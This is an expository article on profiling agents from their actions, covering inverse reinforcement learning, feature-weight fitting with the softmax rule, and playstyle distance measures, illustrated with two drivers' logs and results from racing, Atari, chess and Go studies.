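# Profiling agents from their actions: inferring style and preferences, and telling agents apart

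## What it means to profile an agent

An agent is anything that acts and chooses, such as a person, an animal, a trading program or software built on a language model. Profiling an agent means turning a record of what it did, and in what situations, into a short list of numbers that describes how it tends to choose. Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, drive the same model of car from the same street to the same office every working day for a year, and each car keeps a log. Ana usually takes the motorway and follows the car in front closely. Ben usually takes the back road, leaves a long gap and brakes early for lights. Someone with both logs could describe how each of them drives, and could then try to work out whose car produced an unlabelled third log. She could also ask why Ben avoids the motorway. He may be saving fuel, he may dislike lorries, or he may have taken the back road once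 during roadworks and never switched back.

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Some vocabulary, mostly from the mathematics of sequential decisions, helps explain why.

### The basic terms

A state is the part of the agent's situation at one moment that the model takes into account, such as Ana's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the road she is on. An action is what she does in that state, such as braking or taking the slip road. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, so one morning's drive is one trajectory and a year's log holds a few hundred. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each state. Ana's might be to take the motorway with probability 0.9 on dry mornings and 0.6 on wet ones. Nobody observes a policy directly, only the actions it happened to produce in the states that came up.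 If it never snowed that year, Ana's log contains nothing about how she drives in snow.

A feature is a measurable property of a state, an action or an outcome, such as travel time or fuel used. A feature weight is a number for how strongly a feature pushes the agent's choices, and in which direction. Weights and features together can make up a reward function, which is a score for states or actions that the agent is modelled as trying to make large over time. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the common linear form as

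R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a),

where s is the state, a the action, each φ a feature and each w its weight.

Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes and 2.0 litres of petrol, and the back road takes 26 minutes and 1.4 litres. If Ana's weights are −1 per minute and −5 per litre, the motorway scores −30 and the back road −33, so she takes the motorway. If Ben's weights are −1 per minute and −15 per litre, the scores are −50 and −47, so he takes the back road. Both dislike delay and paying for petrol, but a litre is worth five minutes to Ana and fifteen to Ben. Their choices alone reveal much less than these exact rates, because anyone who would give up more than ten minutes to save a litre would choose the back road, as Ben does.

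A Markov decision process, or MDP, puts these pieces into one model of an agent acting over time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s, and it depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. The discount factor γ, usually a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Driving needs this machinery because choices have consequences further down the road. Closing the gap to a lorry may save Ana a second now and raise the chance that she has to brake hard in a minute. The model says that an agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total

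R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …,

and a policy that reaches the maximum is optimal.

Reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer has the agent's trajectories and every part of the MDP except the reward function, and looks for the reward function that best explains what the agent did. IRL does not require Ana to calculate anything at the junction. In *Recognition of Agents Based on Observation of Their Sequential Behavior*, Qiao and Beling (2013) acknowledge that the agent's real decision process may differ from the MDP, but they still interpret its choices as optimal actions in the MDP.

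### Describing, recognising and explaining

The least demanding goal of profiling is to describe how an agent acts, in terms somebody can use. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools. The paper collects recorded runs of agents built on 80 models, labels what the agent was doing at each step, and looks for traits that would help a developer or user understand how a given model tends to work. It keeps only features that are stable across runs of the same task, carry over from one task to another, and differ between models. The last requirement is a choice, because a description can also include traits that agents share. Ana and Ben both stop at every red light, and a fair description of either would mention it, even though it doesn't help tell them apart.

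Recognising an agent means matching a record of unknown origin to records whose origin is known. The result is a name or a group label. The numbers in the profile don't have to mean anything to a human reader, as long as they are more alike for records from the same agent than for records from different agents.

Explaining an agent's actions is more ambitious, because it requires inferring what the agent wants, and a good explanation should also apply to choices the agent has not yet faced. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) treats recorded trips as evidence of people's latent preferences among routes. The purpose is to recommend better routes, so who made which trip hardly matters.

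Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes explanation, prediction and description as uses of a statistical model, and criticizes researchers in many fields for assuming that a model that explains well must also predict well. With profiles, people are more likely to make the reverse assumption, that a model that predicts well must also explain. A program that picks the right driver out of several hundred may not have captured anything about how that person decides.

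A model that appears to recognise a driver may be recognising the vehicle or the route. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *DriveDNA*, a collection of everyday driving logs from 465 people, point out that in such data the driver's identity goes together with the vehicle, the roads and the traffic. Ana and Ben share a street and a model of car, which simplifies the example but is fairly rare in real life. If Ben moved across town, a program could pick out his log from the first turning, and we would learn nothing about how he drives.

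If Ben's driving log really does stand out because he brakes early, that regularity is enough to recognize him, whatever its cause. Explaining why he brakes early means choosing among causes such as a wish to save fuel, nerves, worn brake pads or a strict driving instructor, and the log may not contain anything that distinguishes them.

A good explanation of agents' behavior also doesn't guarantee that we can tell them apart. If a thousand commuters all take the same road because they want to arrive as soon as possible, we can easily explain their choice but can't use it to distinguish them. Qiao and Beling give the related example of defensive and aggressive drivers, who may have similar goals, such as avoiding a collision. A correct account of those goals can therefore miss what separates the two kinds of driver.

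A profile that describes an agent's motives may still be only a label. Qiao and Beling fit a reward function to each agent and then sort the agents by their fitted rewards. The sorting works if agents who decide alike get similar fitted rewards. The agents need not be rational, and the fitted rewards need not be their real goals.

Wang and colleagues built their tests around these gaps. The tasks include identifying the driver, predicting the next few seconds of that person's driving, and judging whether two stretches of driving under matched conditions came from the same person. They conclude that driver identity, driving style and personalised prediction are "related but not interchangeable".

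### Style, skill, habit and preference

Four everyday words cover overlapping parts of what a log contains, and researchers use them inconsistently, "style" most of all. *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* (Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2017) starts from a review by Sagberg and colleagues, which found that most definitions of driving style agree that styles differ between people or groups, are stable, and are a choice. Many authors took "choice" to mean a conscious preference, but Sagberg and colleagues dropped that requirement and defined style as a characteristic, habitual way of driving. Other researchers keep the requirement. *The Bulgarian Version of the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory*, a study of a questionnaire for drivers, collects definitions of style as a habit, a decision or an attitude, and lists conscious choice among the usual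 features of style.

Wang and colleagues avoid the argument about consciousness by defining style as the stable, driver-specific pattern measured in a car's motion under comparable conditions. They prefer to measure the car's motion rather than the use of the pedals and steering wheel, partly because the same turn of the wheel has different effects in different vehicles. This definition is the most useful one for profiling because it describes behaviour and leaves the cause open.

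Skill is how well an agent can perform the task. Like style, it is stable and varies between people, so a profile can easily pick it up by accident. Itkonen and colleagues separate the two by limiting style to routine behaviour, which excludes a panic reaction in a sudden emergency. The two are harder to separate in practice, because skill can shape style. A driver who knows that her reactions are slow, for example, may keep a long gap behind the car ahead for that reason. In chess, ratings measure skill fairly well, so researchers can check directly whether a profile is picking up skill. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, set out to identify online players from their moves. They also ran the test on players with similar ratings to see whether their method was merely sorting people by strength.

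Psychologists contrast habits with goal-directed actions, which depend on how much the agent currently values the outcome. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, give the example of a learner driver who plans each manoeuvre and with practice starts to change gear automatically. According to Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, habits can form when someone repeats an action in a stable setting, and once formed they are inflexible. One way to test for a habit is to change the value of the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes too. Suppose Ben's employer starts to pay for his petrol and he keeps taking the back road. Either fuel was never the reason, or the route has become a habit. A log that stops before the employer starts paying could not show whether his choice depended on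 the cost of fuel, however long it was.

Many chess players learn a few openings and repeat them for years. The first moves of a game are therefore good evidence of who is playing, but they show little about how that person decides in an unfamiliar position, so McIlroy-Young and colleagues discard them in their main test.

Unlike the other three, a preference is an evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Reward functions are one way to put preferences into numbers, by giving the preferred option the higher score. A preference may never show in behaviour. Ben may prefer the train to either road, but if there is no station, his log will contain no trace of that preference. Behaviour that does appear in a log can have several explanations. When Ana brakes hard behind a lorry, the log records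 her deceleration and perhaps her distance from the lorry. She may value the time she saves by driving close, she may have misjudged the gap, or she may drive close behind everything out of habit.

### Where the methods came from

The study of disputed authorship supplied the first model for recognising people from patterns in what they do. In the early 1960s, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace studied the Federalist papers, a series of essays in support of the United States Constitution, some of which historians could not agree whether to attribute to Alexander Hamilton or James Madison. Obvious measures such as average sentence length did not help. According to a report in Time, the average in the essays of known authorship was 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. But Hamilton used the word "upon" about three times in every thousand words, eighteen times as often as Madison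 did. Mosteller and Wallace relied largely on such filler words because the topic of an essay heavily influences how often other words appear. The same reasoning applies to drivers. A driver's route is roughly comparable to an essay's topic, and the way the driver brakes is comparable to a writer's use of filler words. Researchers have since applied the idea to handwriting, voices and computer code.

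Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, partly to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, where nobody can write down the reward function in advance. An observer often knows which factors someone is weighing, such as speed and cost, but not how much weight each one gets. Arora and Doshi report that Russell also argued that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. If the council closes a road, a driver's old rule for the junction leading to it no longer applies, but the weights he puts on time and fuel still help predict which detour he will take.

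Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first solutions in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Two require the whole policy, one with a separate reward for each state and the other with a weighted sum of features. The third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is the realistic case. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, and the field still faces this problem. Ng and Russell dealt with it by preferring a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This is a sensible way to choose, but it does not guarantee that the chosen function is the agent's own.

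Most of the work that followed used inferred rewards to teach machines to imitate an expert. Qiao and Beling wanted to use them to tell agents apart, a problem they called behaviour-based agent recognition. They distinguished it from activity recognition, which asks what an agent is doing and often needs a list of possible goals or plans beforehand, and from learning by demonstration, which tries to copy the agent. One motivating case was high-frequency trading, where people want to spot new market players and algorithms from their trades but have little hope of learning their exact strategies. Qiao and Beling's approach recognises kinds of agent more than individuals, since all agents with the same pattern of decisions receive the same label.

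McIlroy-Young and colleagues set out to identify individual decision-makers from their decisions alone, a task they called behavioural stylometry. They adapted their technique from speaker verification, in which a system judges whether a recording belongs to a known voice. Chess suited the task because millions of people play it online and leave complete public records of their moves. The researchers were also uneasy that the same method could link an anonymous account to its owner.

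### Counts, weights and vectors

The profiles in this literature take three forms. The simplest is a set of counts, or of rates and averages calculated from them. Ana's might record that she takes the motorway on 90 per cent of trips, keeps an average gap of 1.1 seconds and stops hard four times in every hundred kilometres. Anyone can read such a profile, and it requires no theory of why she drives as she does. But it also reflects road conditions. She would probably stop hard more often in a year with more lorries, even if her policy stayed the same.

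Fitting weights is an attempt to separate the agent from its circumstances. Ana's profile would then be the pair −1 per minute and −5 per litre, inferred from the choices she made among the options she had. An observer can use these weights to predict what she will do at a junction she has never seen. The method depends on assumptions about which features to include and how weights turn into actions. If Ana takes the motorway because she enjoys driving fast, a model that includes only time and fuel will still produce two weights, which will look no different from correct ones.

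A learned vector, or style vector, is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an agent's records, without features chosen by hand. Researchers train the network on records from many agents until records from the same agent produce similar vectors and records from different agents produce dissimilar ones. In the chess work, the network turns each game into 512 numbers, and a player's profile is the average over that player's games. Two players whose vectors are close together probably play alike in some respect, but finding out how takes further work because none of the numbers has a meaning fixed in advance.

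## Describing an agent by what it does and how often

The simplest profile is the share of each action in the log. Suppose Ana's log holds 10,000 moments. If she was accelerating in 2,500 of them, holding her speed in 6,500 and braking in 1,000, her profile is (0.25, 0.65, 0.10). The profile doesn't record the situation behind each action, so a calm driver can look nervous on a route full of traffic lights.

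Even so, action shares are sometimes enough to recognise an agent. In *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, Lin, Chiu and Wu (2024) matched samples of video-game play to players. Each sample contained 1,024 pairs of game screen and action. Using only the overall mix of actions, they picked the right one of 24 people in a racing game 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. They also identified 20 AI agents without error in Ms. Pac-Man, but were right only 25 per cent of the time in Asterix, another arcade game.

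### Counting within each state

A more careful profile has a separate set of shares for each state. If N(s) is the number of times the agent was in state s, and N(s, a) the number of times it took action a there, the empirical policy is

π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s).

If Ana met 20 amber lights and accelerated at 10 of them, her entry for accelerating at an amber light is 0.5. A route with many lights no longer makes a driver look nervous, because the profile measures what drivers do once they reach a light.

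A state that never came up has no entry, since the formula would divide zero by zero. When the aim is to copy an expert, the usual remedy, described in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022), is to treat every action in that state as equally likely. A machine copying Ana needs such a rule because it has to act when it snows, even if the record contains no snowy days. In a profile, though, an invented entry is worse than a blank, because it will look like evidence when someone compares two agents. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) measures how much the record leaves out by the "missing mass", the total probability of the states it does not contain.

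The empirical policy also omits how often each state occurred. A table of the share of time steps spent in each combination of state and action keeps that information. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a version of this table, the state-action occupancy, in which later time steps count for less. Dividing each entry by the total for its state recovers the policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that two policies with the same occupancy visit the same states and act the same way in each of them.

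Neither table records the order of actions. Suppose one driver accelerates or brakes at random, with equal probability, at every amber light, while another alternates between the two. Both have an entry of 0.5 for each action. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) makes the general point that equal occupancies do not imply the same distribution of trajectories. This matters when an agent's choices depend on its own past. Adding the relevant part of that past to the state, here what the driver did at the last light, fixes the problem but creates more states, with fewer visits to each.

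### Adding up features

Instead of counting actions, one can add up features of the situations the agent got itself into. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the feature expectations of a policy π as

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ],

where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over the trajectories that the policy would produce. To estimate μ from a log, compute the discounted total for each recorded trajectory and average the totals. Take a single feature that equals 1 when Ana is less than a second behind the car in front, and let γ be 0.9. A three-step trip with values 1, 1, 0 has the total 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A trip with values 0, 1, 1 has the total 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The average is 1.805. Both trips contain two close moments, but the first scores higher because its close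 moments came earlier.

If the agent's reward is a weighted sum of these features, its expected total reward is the dot product of the weights and μ. Two drivers with the same feature expectations therefore do equally well under any choice of weights, however differently they drive. Feature expectations also take little data to estimate. In Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the number of trajectories needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

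Abbeel and Ng tested this kind of description on a simulated motorway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. When the driver tried to avoid collisions, he spent about 60 per cent of the time in the right-hand lane and hit nobody. When he tried to hit as many cars as possible, his collision score was 0.117. Two other styles had the same collision score, 0.060. In one, he drove off the road on the right and came back on to hit cars, and in the other he stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic. A profile that recorded only collisions could not separate these two styles, even though the driver wants to crash in one and doesn't care in the other. Lane features separate them easily, but someone has to choose to include those features.

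Even a good list of features does not determine an agent's policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that several policies can have the same expected feature counts. Abbeel and Ng show one way this can happen. If a driver tosses a coin each morning to choose between a considerate and an aggressive style, her expected feature counts are exactly halfway between those of the two styles. A driver who is moderate every day could have the same expected counts.

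### How finely to divide the states

A profile of how often an agent takes each action in each state depends on which situations are treated as the same state. Abbeel and Ng encountered this in a second experiment, in which an expert crossed a grid of 128 by 128 cells to collect rewards. One program copied what the expert had done in each cell, and moved at random in cells missing from the record. Another divided the grid into 64 large blocks and copied the expert's action frequencies within each block. With few recorded trajectories, the block program did better because it had data for almost the whole grid. But it never matched the expert, however many trajectories it had, because the expert acted differently in different parts of a block.

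Comparing two agents is harder than copying one, because both must have visited the same states. This almost never happens in a video game if each distinct screen is a state. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, point out that even an image of 8 by 8 pixels with 16 levels of brightness has 16⁶⁴ possible values. They proposed a measure called Playstyle Distance, which compares two records in four steps.

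1. Turn each observation (four consecutive screens) into a discrete state. A neural network compresses the screens into a short code, by default 20 binary digits, which allows 2²⁰ or about a million states. The researchers train it both to rebuild the screens from the code and to predict the player's action, without any labels for style.
2. Keep only the states that appear in both records, by default at least twice in each.
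3. In each shared state, measure the distance between the two agents' action distributions.
4. Average these distances, weighting each state by how often the first agent visited it. Do the same with the second agent's visits, and take the mean of the two averages.

The distance is undefined if the two agents share no states. For the third step, the paper specifies the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. But for discrete actions, its appendix computes the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the researchers fit a normal distribution to each agent's actions and compare the means and spreads.

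### A worked example

Suppose the actions are accelerating, holding speed and braking, in that order, and that Ben never took the motorway during the logged period.

| State | Ana's visits | Ana's action shares | Ben's visits | Ben's action shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber light | 20 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 60 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Slow lorry ahead | 80 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 40 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Clear motorway | 100 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0 | none |

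At an amber light the distance is √(0.4² + 0² + 0.4²) = 0.566. Behind a lorry it is √(0.1² + 0² + 0.1²) = 0.141. Weighted by Ana's visits to these two states, the average distance is (20 × 0.566 + 80 × 0.141) / 100 = 0.226. Weighted by Ben's visits, it is (60 × 0.566 + 40 × 0.141) / 100 = 0.396. Ben's average is higher because he met more amber lights, where he and Ana differ most. The Playstyle Distance is the mean of the two averages, 0.311.

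Suppose we also count the motorway and treat Ben's missing entry as the greatest possible difference, √2 or about 1.414. The average over Ana's visits rises to 0.820, and the overall distance almost doubles to 0.608, even though we have learned nothing about how Ben drives on a motorway.

Counting a missing state as a maximal difference can also produce a wrong match. For example, an unlabelled log that Ana recorded in a month when the motorway was closed might have the same visits and action shares at lights and behind lorries as her old log. When only shared states are compared, the new log's distance is 0 from Ana's old log and 0.311 from Ben's. If the missing motorway counts as a maximal difference, the distance from Ana's old log rises to 0.354, and the program attributes her driving to Ben.

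Avoiding the motorway may well be part of Ben's style, and leaving out unshared states discards that information. The comparison still captures much of it if the junction before the motorway is itself a state and the turn is an action, because both drivers pass the junction and choose differently there.

### How well it works

The main test of Playstyle Distance used the racing simulator TORCS and 25 versions of a rule-based driver, combining five target speeds with five levels of random noise in the controls. Lin and colleagues collected two samples of 1,024 observation-action pairs from each version and checked whether each sample's nearest match in the other batch came from the same driver. It did 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 91.2 per cent when the candidates differed only in speed and 81.3 per cent when they differed only in noise. Guessing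 would score 20 per cent on either. With raw or shrunken screens as states, the samples had no states in common and accuracy was no better than guessing.

In a second racing game, with six people in each experiment, accuracy was 93.1 per cent for styles of using a speed boost and above 99 per cent for three other aspects of driving, such as keeping to the road or the grass. The researchers had asked each person to keep to a consistent style, which makes the task easier than recognising people who are just playing. In seven Atari games, with 20 trained agents in each, accuracy ranged from 79.7 to 98.7 per cent.

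Without the weighting, when every shared state counted equally, accuracy on the five speeds fell from 91.2 to 76.0 per cent, probably because rarely visited states have unreliable action shares. The choice of distance mattered even more. For the speed-boost styles, accuracy was 93.1 per cent with the Euclidean distance but 37.4 per cent with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure built on ratios of probabilities. The ratio becomes infinite when one agent never took an action that the other took, which must happen constantly with a handful of visits per state. Summing the absolute differences in probability gave 95.3 per cent, but the researchers kept the Euclidean distance because it is in common use and extends to continuous actions.

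A Euclidean distance between lists of probabilities treats any two different actions as equally far apart, so braking gently is as far from braking hard as from accelerating. *RevengeBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can reconstruct a game-playing program's policy from its behaviour, compares actions differently depending on the game. It treats all wrong directions in a snake game as equally wrong, but grades a wrong raise in poker by its size.

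Lin and colleagues also varied the number of possible states. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the TORCS drivers.

| Possible states | Five speeds | Five noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4 | 38.3 |
| 2⁴ | 70.9 | 52.8 |
| 2⁸ | 68.9 | 63.9 |
| 2¹⁶ | 89.7 | 78.3 |
| 2²⁰ | 91.2 | 81.3 |
| 2³² | 84.5 | 74.5 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 66.4 | 55.7 |
| Raw screens | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The noise column peaks in the middle, as expected. In the speed column, surprisingly, a single state does better than 16 or 256. Presumably a faster driver uses the accelerator differently over the whole lap, so pooling everything into one state loses little, but this doesn't explain why a few states are worse than one.

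The best division into states also depends on which part of the behaviour is studied. Lin and colleagues (2024) identified 200 Go players, using 100 games per player to learn from and 100 to test on. A division into 4⁸ states gave 97.0 per cent accuracy on the first ten moves of each game but only 50.0 per cent on full games, where it grouped positions that call for different moves. With 16⁸ states, accuracy on full games was 96.5 per cent.

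### Playstyle Similarity

The same 2024 paper uses three divisions at once instead of choosing one: a single state, the usual 2²⁰ states, and a much finer division. On the 25 TORCS drivers, this raised accuracy from 73.3 to 77.5 per cent and removed the need to discard states visited only once. But in full games of Go, the mixture's accuracy was 90.0 per cent, lower than the finer divisions achieved alone.

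The paper then divides the distance in each shared state by the average distance and converts the result, d, into a similarity, e⁻ᵈ. Identical behaviour scores 1 and very different behaviour scores close to 0. Playstyle Similarity is the sum of these similarities divided by the number of states that appear in either record, so it also counts states that appear in only one record, with a similarity of zero.

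In the worked example, if the average distance is 0.354, the similarity of Ana's and Ben's driving is 0.202 at amber lights and 0.670 behind lorries. The sum is 0.872, and dividing by three states gives 0.291. Ana's log from the month of the closed motorway now scores 2/3 = 0.667 against her old log and 0.872/2 = 0.436 against Ben's, so it is correctly matched to her. But if a finer division splits the clear motorway into three states, her score against her own log drops to 2/5 = 0.400, which is below 0.436, and the log is again wrongly matched to Ben.

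The new measure, Playstyle Similarity, was over 90 per cent accurate on the racing and Atari games from 512 observation-action pairs, less than half a typical game. It did worse than Playstyle Distance on 2048, a puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after every move. The researchers saved ten versions of one learning program and tried to tell which version had played a given game. Playstyle Distance was right 98.9 per cent of the time and Playstyle Similarity 71.3 per cent. As in the example, two games by the same version share few positions, here because the tiles are random, and Playstyle Similarity treats that as a difference in style.

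A description of style should also show how much two agents differ, so the researchers checked whether similarity falls steadily as a driver's speed or noise moves away from a reference driver's. With the slowest and least noisy driver as the reference, Playstyle Similarity ordered nine of ten sequences correctly, while the original distance ordered three. With a reference from the middle of the range, Playstyle Similarity ordered only three of ten correctly. Its scores are much better for finding the nearest match than for ranking the other drivers.

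Lin's doctoral dissertation, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps these measures and examines why they work. In one experiment, Lin trained the network that defines the states without the action-prediction task. The average number of shared states fell from about 188 to 1.4, and accuracy on the five noise levels fell from 72.7 to 40.9 per cent. Usable states apparently have to group screens by what they mean for the player's decision, because grouping them by appearance leaves almost no shared states to compare.

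The dissertation also compares counting with the learned vectors of behavioural stylometry on full games of Go. With 100 games per player, the best variant of Playstyle Similarity reached 97.5 per cent and an improved version of the stylometry method reached 98.5 per cent. With ten games, they reached 45.5 and 70.0 per cent, so counting needed considerably more data to do nearly as well.

Lin interprets the counts through a theory in which an agent chooses the action it expects to lead to the beliefs it most prefers. In this theory, a discrete state together with the chosen action is a visible sign of the agent's preference at that moment. The accuracy figures don't test this theory, because the Playstyle Distance between Ana and Ben depends only on how often each of them was in the shared states and what they did there. The distance would be the same if Ben were braking purely out of habit.

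## Fitting feature weights to an agent's choices

An observer can count an agent's actions from a record of what it did, but to fit feature weights she also needs to know what else it could have done. Ben's trip on the back road is evidence of how he values fuel and time only if the motorway was open that morning.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes to the same destination. Each route has an efficiency score, which is negative travel time, and a sustainability score, which is negative fuel consumption. The city route scores (−1.8, −2.0) and the highway (−2.1, −1.2), so the highway is a little slower and uses much less fuel. For a driver with weights (2, 1), the weighted sum of features, R = w·φ, is −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway.

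### From scores to probabilities

A driver who always took the higher-scoring route would never go through the city. Real drivers are less consistent, so a fit needs a rule that turns scores into probabilities. The usual choice is the softmax rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule:

P(i | w) = exp(β w·φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β w·φⱼ).

Here φᵢ is the feature list of option i, and the sum runs over all options on the menu. The consistency parameter β is zero for an agent that chooses at random. As β grows, the probability that the agent chooses the best option approaches 1.

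With two options, only the difference between their scores matters. With weights (2, 1), the highway scores 0.2 higher than the city, so its probability is 55 per cent if β is 1 and 88 per cent if β is 10. A driver with weights (3, 1) cares more about time, and the scores become −7.4 for the city and −7.5 for the highway. With β = 1, the highway's probability falls to 47.5 per cent.

The formula contains β and w only as a product, so weights (2, 1) with β = 1 predict the same choices as weights (20, 10) with β = 0.1. We therefore can't tell from any record of choices whether a driver has strong preferences but chooses erratically, or has mild preferences but chooses consistently. Researchers usually set β to 1 or fix the overall size of the weights. With β set to 1, two drivers who trade time for fuel at the same rate will get different weights if one chooses less consistently.

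Economists call this the multinomial logit model, and have used it since the 1970s to study how people choose among a limited number of options, such as ways of getting to work. They assume that a person always takes the option with the highest utility, but that the observer can't see part of that utility. If the unseen parts are independent and have a bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the softmax formula. A driver with a low β may therefore be choosing carefully for reasons that the observer's features leave out, rather than making mistakes.

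### Observed features minus predicted features

Suppose a record contains a series of separate choices, and let cₜ be the option the agent took at choice t. The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that they assign to the whole record, which is the product of the softmax probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

L(w) = Σₜ [ β w·φ(cₜ) − log Σⱼ exp(β w·φⱼ) ].

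The best-fitting weights are those that make L as large as possible. To find them, differentiate L with respect to w. The first term gives β times the features of the chosen option. The second gives β times the average features of the menu, with each option weighted by its probability under the current weights:

∇L(w) = β Σₜ [ φ(cₜ) − Σⱼ P(j | w) φⱼ ].

So the gradient is the observed features minus the features that the current weights predict. If the driver used less fuel than predicted, the next step raises the weight on sustainability. The steps continue until the observed and predicted features match. They cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum because L has none, but L can be flat at its maximum, where many different weights fit equally well.

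The two routes produce such a ridge. Suppose a driver makes 100 trips and takes the highway on 55 of them. Starting weights of (0, 0) predict an even split, with average features of (−1.95, −1.60), while the observed averages are (−1.965, −1.56). The difference is (−0.015, 0.04), so the first step lowers the efficiency weight and raises the sustainability weight. Small steps in this direction end near (−0.08, 0.22), which reproduces the 55 per cent and implies that the driver slightly enjoys delay. If the researcher forbids negative weights, the same procedure ends at (0, 0.25), which implies that the driver doesn't care about time. But the driver's real weights could well be (2, 1), which also predict 55 per cent.

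One menu gives only one equation for the weights. The highway's features minus the city's are (−0.3, 0.8), so any weights that satisfy −0.3w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0.2 fit the record. More trips with the same menu would make the 0.2 more precise, but would not show which weights on that line are right. A second menu can, such as two routes that use the same fuel, with features (−1, −1) and (−2, −1). Weights (2, 1) give the faster route a probability of 88 per cent and weights (0, 0.25) give it 50 per cent, so a dozen trips would usually be enough to tell which pair is right. Varied menus remove this ambiguity, but theorems show that others remain after any amount of observed behaviour.

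Two sets of weights that a menu can separate may still take many observations to tell apart. On the original menu, weights (2, 1) and (3, 1) predict 55 and 47.5 per cent. That gap reaches twice the standard error only after about 180 trips, most of a working year.

### When each choice leads to others

When Ana takes the slip road, she is choosing about twenty minutes of motorway driving. The score of that action depends on what she will do later, which depends on her weights. Changing the weights therefore changes the predicted route and its features, so the observer has to solve the planning problem again at each step of the fit. This is the main reason IRL takes so much computation.

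One approach treats each complete trajectory as a single option the agent can choose. A trajectory whose features sum to f has probability proportional to exp(w·f), and the gradient is again observed minus predicted features. But a trip with 20 junctions and three exits at each has about 3.5 billion possible routes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) avoids listing them by repeating four steps.

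1. Working backwards from the destination, give each stretch of road a number that adds up the exponentiated rewards of all routes from there to the end.
2. At each junction, divide the number for each exit by the total for all exits. This gives the probability of taking that exit.
3. Working forwards from the start, use these probabilities to calculate how often the driver should pass along each stretch.
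4. Multiply these expected visits by the features of each stretch, subtract the result from the observed features, and adjust the weights accordingly.

The calculation is exact if each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road map. If outcomes are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. When luck matters, the approximation can overvalue actions that have a small chance of a very good result, as if the agent could choose the outcome.

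A different approach applies the softmax rule at each junction, scoring each exit by the best route that follows it. Suppose three routes have the same reward, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The trajectory version gives each route a probability of one third, while the junction version gives the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. The junction version can also give different figures for the return trip. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a defect, since the best route may not be the most probable. The trajectory version is also awkward when two routes differ only in which side of a small square they pass. It counts them as two full options, and together they take probability from every other route.

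### Four families of algorithm

IRL algorithms differ mainly in how they deal with the many weights that fit the same behaviour.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the expert's feature expectations. It starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies to beat, and repeats until no weights put the expert ahead by more than a small margin. At that point, some mixture of the listed policies has almost the same feature expectations as the expert, and so performs almost as well whatever the expert's true weights are. In the grid experiment, the algorithm came close to the expert after far fewer trajectories than the programs that copied actions. The guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm may never recover the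 true reward.

They nevertheless published the weights for the driving styles they had acted out in a simulator. The table shows some of them.

| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
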